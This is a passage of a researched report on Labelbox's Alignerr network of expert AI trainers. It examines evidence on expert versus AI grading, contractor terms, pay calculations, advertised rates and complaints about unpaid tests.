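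*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) compared automated scores with people's choices on about 5,200 pairs of answers and found that the two agreed about 68% of the time. Where they disagreed, models trained on the automated labels did better than models trained on the human ones. The comparison used a single dataset and did not test legal or medical judgment, but it shows that human labels are not always more useful than automated ones.

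The 2026 work on GIM makes a good case for using AI graders when experts have already written the criteria. Patel and colleagues had five AI models grade the same answers, and the average correlation between two graders' scores was 0.92. The graders differed in leniency by up to 8.2 percentage points, but the researchers corrected for this statistically, and the resulting rankings of models were almost identical. Agreement doesn't prove that the graders are right, since models can share errors. Still, about 9,000 hours of expert work supported more than a million AI-graded scores, which people could hardly have produced themselves.

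*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) takes this division of labor further by having AI models label large amounts of text and sending experts the cases where the models disagree. The experts' decisions go into a written codebook that guides later labeling, so one decision can cover many cases. If this works as well for training data, labs may need fewer expert hours per label, though each hour would matter more. The method can miss errors when all the models agree on the wrong label, because no expert would review those cases.

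This evidence suggests that Labelbox's claim was too broad. AI graders can do much of the scoring once someone has decided what a good answer contains. In both 2026 studies, experts still made that decision, which fits Sharma's narrower argument that labs need experts to define good work. Neither study was designed to test the open questions on Labelbox's list, though. A question such as whether to hedge may have no correct answer. The lawyer can explain what tends to happen to clients who get overconfident advice, but the customer still has to choose.

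Having a person involved does not guarantee better work. In a pilot for GIM, 246 people worked on its problems using any tools they liked, including AI. The average participant scored near the middle of the model rankings, while the top 15 beat every model working alone. The researchers picked those 15 by their scores on the same test, so some of their lead was probably luck. Participants also had only about 15 minutes per problem. The gap still suggests that a lab gains much more from some experts than from others, so it is important to know how good Alignerr's are.

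### Evidence on the quality of Alignerr's data

No public study measures the quality of the network's data, and no paper or dataset appears to credit Alignerr's experts. Labelbox summarized GIM on its blog in May 2026 without saying whether the network supplied any of the problems. GIM therefore shows what careful expert work involves but is not evidence about Alignerr.

Labelbox quotes a customer on its managed services page who reports a "2X increase in data quality" over other vendors within two months. The customer does not say how it measured quality or which vendors it compared, so the quote is mainly evidence that the customer was satisfied.

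A lab could run a convincing study without much difficulty. It could give the same few hundred tasks to Alignerr's experts, a rival's experts and an AI model, then have independent specialists grade the work without knowing who produced it. Labs that buy from several suppliers may well do this privately, but they have little reason to publish their findings.

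## Pay, contracts and the supply of work

Alignerr's experts are independent contractors who work project by project. When a project suits someone's skills and availability, Alignerr emails them the details, including the pay rate, and they decide whether to take it. Alignerr does not promise a steady supply of projects and tells new members that it is "completely normal" to log in and find none.

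### The terms an expert accepts

Alignerr's undated advertisement *AI Training for Law (Freelance, Remote)* describes the job as a "1099 contract role", after the US tax form that reports contractors' income. Applicants must already have the right to work where they live, and Alignerr neither sponsors visas nor supplies employment documents. The same terms appear in *Software Engineer, LPC*, an Alignerr advertisement for people who know LPC, a programming language used in text-based online games.

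The expected hours vary. Simplify's *AI Training for Generalist* (2025) lets people set their own hours. A backend programming job listed on Catalitium (2026) in March required at least 15 hours a week from an "at-will" contractor, which normally means either side can end the arrangement at any time. Alignerr's *Precision Medicine Data Lead* and *Digital Health Strategist* both list a commitment of 10 to 40 hours a week. These figures probably describe the time an expert should have free, since Alignerr does not guarantee that much work.

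Experts read and accept the contract inside their Alignerr accounts. The company does not appear to have published the text, so its terms on confidentiality and ownership are unclear to outsiders. The contract very likely gives Labelbox or its customer the rights to the work, since Labelbox could hardly sell the data otherwise. These clauses are worth checking before signing for anyone with another job, because they could conflict with that job's terms. A university researcher, for example, may already have promised the university rights to some of what they write.

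Clarkson Law Firm says in *AI Trainer / Tasker Misclassification* that it is investigating whether Alignerr, Scale AI and others wrongly classify employees as contractors and fail to pay them for training time. This is an advertisement for clients, not a lawsuit or a court's finding. US courts generally consider how much a company controls the work, so detailed instructions and screenshots would support the case that these workers are employees, though their freedom to turn down projects would weaken it.

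### How work becomes pay

Alignerr pays by the hour on some projects and by the task or conversation turn on others. For recordings, it may pay by the length of the audio or video, regardless of how long the editing takes.

Hubstaff and Labelbox both time work on hourly projects in Labelbox's editor, but pay is based on Labelbox's timer, according to Alignerr's *How to configure the Hubstaff app for Labelling*. That timer pauses when the editor is idle, so half an hour spent reading on paper could be mostly unpaid.

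On per-task projects, Alignerr pays only for work that has passed review. Some projects also require a separate "Accepted" status, and a completed task without it earns nothing. If a half-hour task pays $30, an expert earns $60 an hour when every task is accepted, but $48 when one in five is not. An expert could lose pay for a correct answer if the reviewers share an error. Alignerr always pays reviewers by the hour, so they do not run this risk.

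Task rates can also change during a project, and Alignerr pays the rate in force when the expert submits the work. An expert could therefore start a long task at one rate and be paid for it at a lower one.

Alignerr's *When do I get paid?* says the pay week runs from Monday to Sunday and the money should arrive by the following Friday, though payment for work still awaiting approval can take longer. Alignerr pays through Stripe or PayPal, depending on the expert's country, and its *How to Set up Payments?* warns that Stripe holds the first payment for seven days. People hired through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, are paid there instead. aitrainer.work's *Is Alignerr Legit?* (2026), last updated in December 2025, described fortnightly payments through another company, Deel. That was probably out of date or wrong, since Alignerr's example of its weekly schedule uses dates from April 2025.

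Experts may, at their own risk, have their pay sent to someone else's bank account. This helps people without an account, but it also makes it easier for one person to work under another's name. Alignerr does require a new identity check before an expert can switch payment methods.

### What Labelbox says experts earn

In July 2025 Labelbox reported that its domain experts earned from $35 to more than $125 an hour, with an average of $50 to $75. About 20% earned over $90 and nearly 10% over $120. Labelbox took the figures from "internal benchmarks" but did not say how many people they covered, over what period, or whether it weighted them by hours worked.

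The figures are consistent, but only barely if the average is $50. If 10% of experts earn $120, another 10% earn $90, and everyone else earns the $35 minimum, the average is $49. An overall average of $50 would leave the other 80% with an average of about $36 at most, while an overall average of $75 would leave them with at most $67.50. Labelbox did not publish a median, which would have shown what a typical expert earns.

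Several of Alignerr's advertisements start well below $35. Two of the lowest-paid jobs involve running projects rather than doing the tasks. Alignerr's *Subject Matter Expert, Mathematics (Contract)* designs a project's workflow and writes its guidelines, and Labelbox has advertised for project leads at even lower rates. The only advertisement here aimed at workers in Asia is Alignerr's *AI Training Specialist*, for general rating and labeling in India. Alignerr also ran it in Thailand.

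| Work | Location | Advertised hourly rate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | US and five other countries | $15–$60 for US candidates | Undated |
| LPC programming | Remote | $15–$150 for US candidates | Undated |
| General writing and rating | US | $15–$150 | October 2025 |
| Backend programming | US preferred | $25–$100 | March 2026 |
| Precision medicine data | Remote | $40–$80 | Undated |
| Digital health | Remote | $35–$75 | Undated |
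| General rating and labeling | India, Thailand | $40–$120 | Undated |
| Mathematics project design | US | $25–$38 | Undated |
| Project lead | US | $20–$35 | Undated |

A range of $15 to $150 is too wide to be much use to an applicant. The matching rates in India and Thailand suggest that Alignerr does not always advertise lower pay in poorer countries, but people there may still get offers nearer the bottom of the range. Alignerr warns in its law advertisement that rates outside the United States may differ. In December 2025, aitrainer.work put actual pay well below the top of the range, at about $15 an hour for generalists and $30 to $40 for specialists and programmers, but did not say how many people it had asked.

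The best current comparison of pay is AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which draws on the platforms' public job boards. On December 4, 2026, Alignerr's median advertised rate for math and science jobs open to US residents was $100, compared with $90 across all platforms. For red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave), Alignerr's median was $63, compared with $90 overall. Alignerr had the highest median for jobs listed under English, at $160, perhaps because these included specialist jobs that require English.

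The medians show what Alignerr offers, but not how many people it hired at those rates or how many hours they worked. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gives a market-wide median of $60 for coding, within the average range Labelbox reported for its own experts in 2025.

### The forecast of $150 to $250 an hour

In its July 2025 report, Labelbox also predicted that pay for "elite AI trainers" would reach $150 to $250 an hour within 18 months, or by mid-January 2027. The industry's highest advertised rates reached that range before then. In January 2026, USC Viterbi's *Handshake Opportunity* (2026) listed work for STEM academics at $160 to $185 an hour, about ten hours a week. In October, Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) described rates "reaching $150 an hour and beyond", along with precarious conditions even for elite workers. By December, Surge AI's median hourly rate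 for law, medicine and finance jobs open to US residents was $300, according to AITraining.jobs.

It is less clear whether the forecast came true at Alignerr, because Labelbox does not appear to have published what its best-paid experts now earn. Alignerr's median is $160 for English jobs, which is within the predicted range, and $100 for math and science jobs, which is below it. The forecast was also fairly easy to meet, because Labelbox did not define "elite" and nearly a tenth of its experts were reportedly already earning over $120. A 25% raise would have taken them above $150.

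### From an hourly rate to an income

Labelbox converted $35 an hour into $70,000 a year and $110 an hour into $220,000, which assumes 40 paid hours a week for 50 weeks. Someone who gets ten hours a week at $35 earns $17,500 over the same 50 weeks. Labelbox compares its highest rates with those of senior consultants, experienced software engineers and lawyers. But US contractors usually pay for their own health insurance and time off, as well as the employer's share of payroll tax, so the same income is worth less to them than a salary.

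Unpaid tests lower the real hourly rate further. An expert who spends two unpaid hours on tests and then works eight paid hours at $50 earns $400 for ten hours, or $40 an hour. If the tests take six hours and the project ends after ten paid hours, the rate falls to about $31. If the project lasts 100 paid hours, the rate is about $47. An expert deciding whether to take a long test therefore needs to know how long the project is likely to last.

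Unpaid waiting is common in the wider industry. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15. It is unclear whether any of them worked through Alignerr. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Alignerr advertises much higher rates for specialists, but its experts can also go without work.

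### Waiting, unpaid tests and removal

An expert can have only three job applications open at Alignerr at once. Labelbox's size figures include four million people, but how many of them compete for the same work is unknown. Experiences seem to differ widely. aitrainer.work reported in 2025 that some people got tasks immediately while others waited for a project to launch.

Alignerr acknowledges in *Why is the pay rate not visible* that a few projects do not pay for their evaluation phase and that it sometimes reveals the rate only after selecting someone. It sensibly advises experts not to start work until they are sure of the rate, but they may have to take an unpaid test before finding out whether the job is worth it.

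Pietro R. (2026), the founder of aitrainer.work, describes much longer unpaid tests in *Contractors Say Alignerr Now Mirrors Outlier After the Upcraft Deal*, which summarizes Reddit complaints from April and May 2026. In the typical account, a short paid trial led to a second, unpaid test of three to six hours, and some people reported a third unpaid stage. Some who passed everything said that Alignerr removed them within two weeks, giving reasons such as "calibration drift" or "fit". Others complained about slow support.

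The article does not link to the individual posts or count them, so readers cannot tell how common these experiences were. Pietro R. connects the problems to Labelbox's purchase of Upcraft, mainly because they followed it. However, at least one similar complaint was posted nine months before the purchase. In Glassdoor's *Unprofessional experience* (2025), a contractor reported that Alignerr removed them right after they completed the paperwork, with only a vague reference to "Section 5" of the agreement.

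According to Pietro R., Labelbox had not publicly addressed the complaints about unpaid tests. Alignerr's help page confirms that some evaluation is unpaid but gives no limit on its length. A simple rule, such as paying for any test longer than an hour, would remove much of the problem.

### How satisfied are the experts?

Labelbox says its internal surveys and satisfaction scores show that trainers find the work "both intellectually rewarding and personally meaningful". It has not published the questions, the scores or the number of people who answered.

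Some independent reviews are favorable too. In January 2026, a Glassdoor reviewer said that people check the assessments and still find a project for someone who fails one, but found the deadlines stressful. In June, another called the work tedious but wrote that Alignerr did pay, "unlike other freelance ai companies". Bryant (2026), a blogger, found that Trustpilot ratings were mostly positive while Glassdoor's were much more critical. The two sites may attract people at different stages, with some Trustpilot reviewers writing just after a pleasant interview, before they have had to wait for a project.

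Reviews like these are useful for learning what can happen, especially when several people independently describe the same problem, but not how often it happens, because people choose whether to post. A company survey could measure that if Labelbox sent it to everyone who had signed a contract and published the response rate. But if Labelbox surveyed only people with current projects, it left out those most likely to be unhappy. Experts who find the work meaningful may also object to a six-hour unpaid test.
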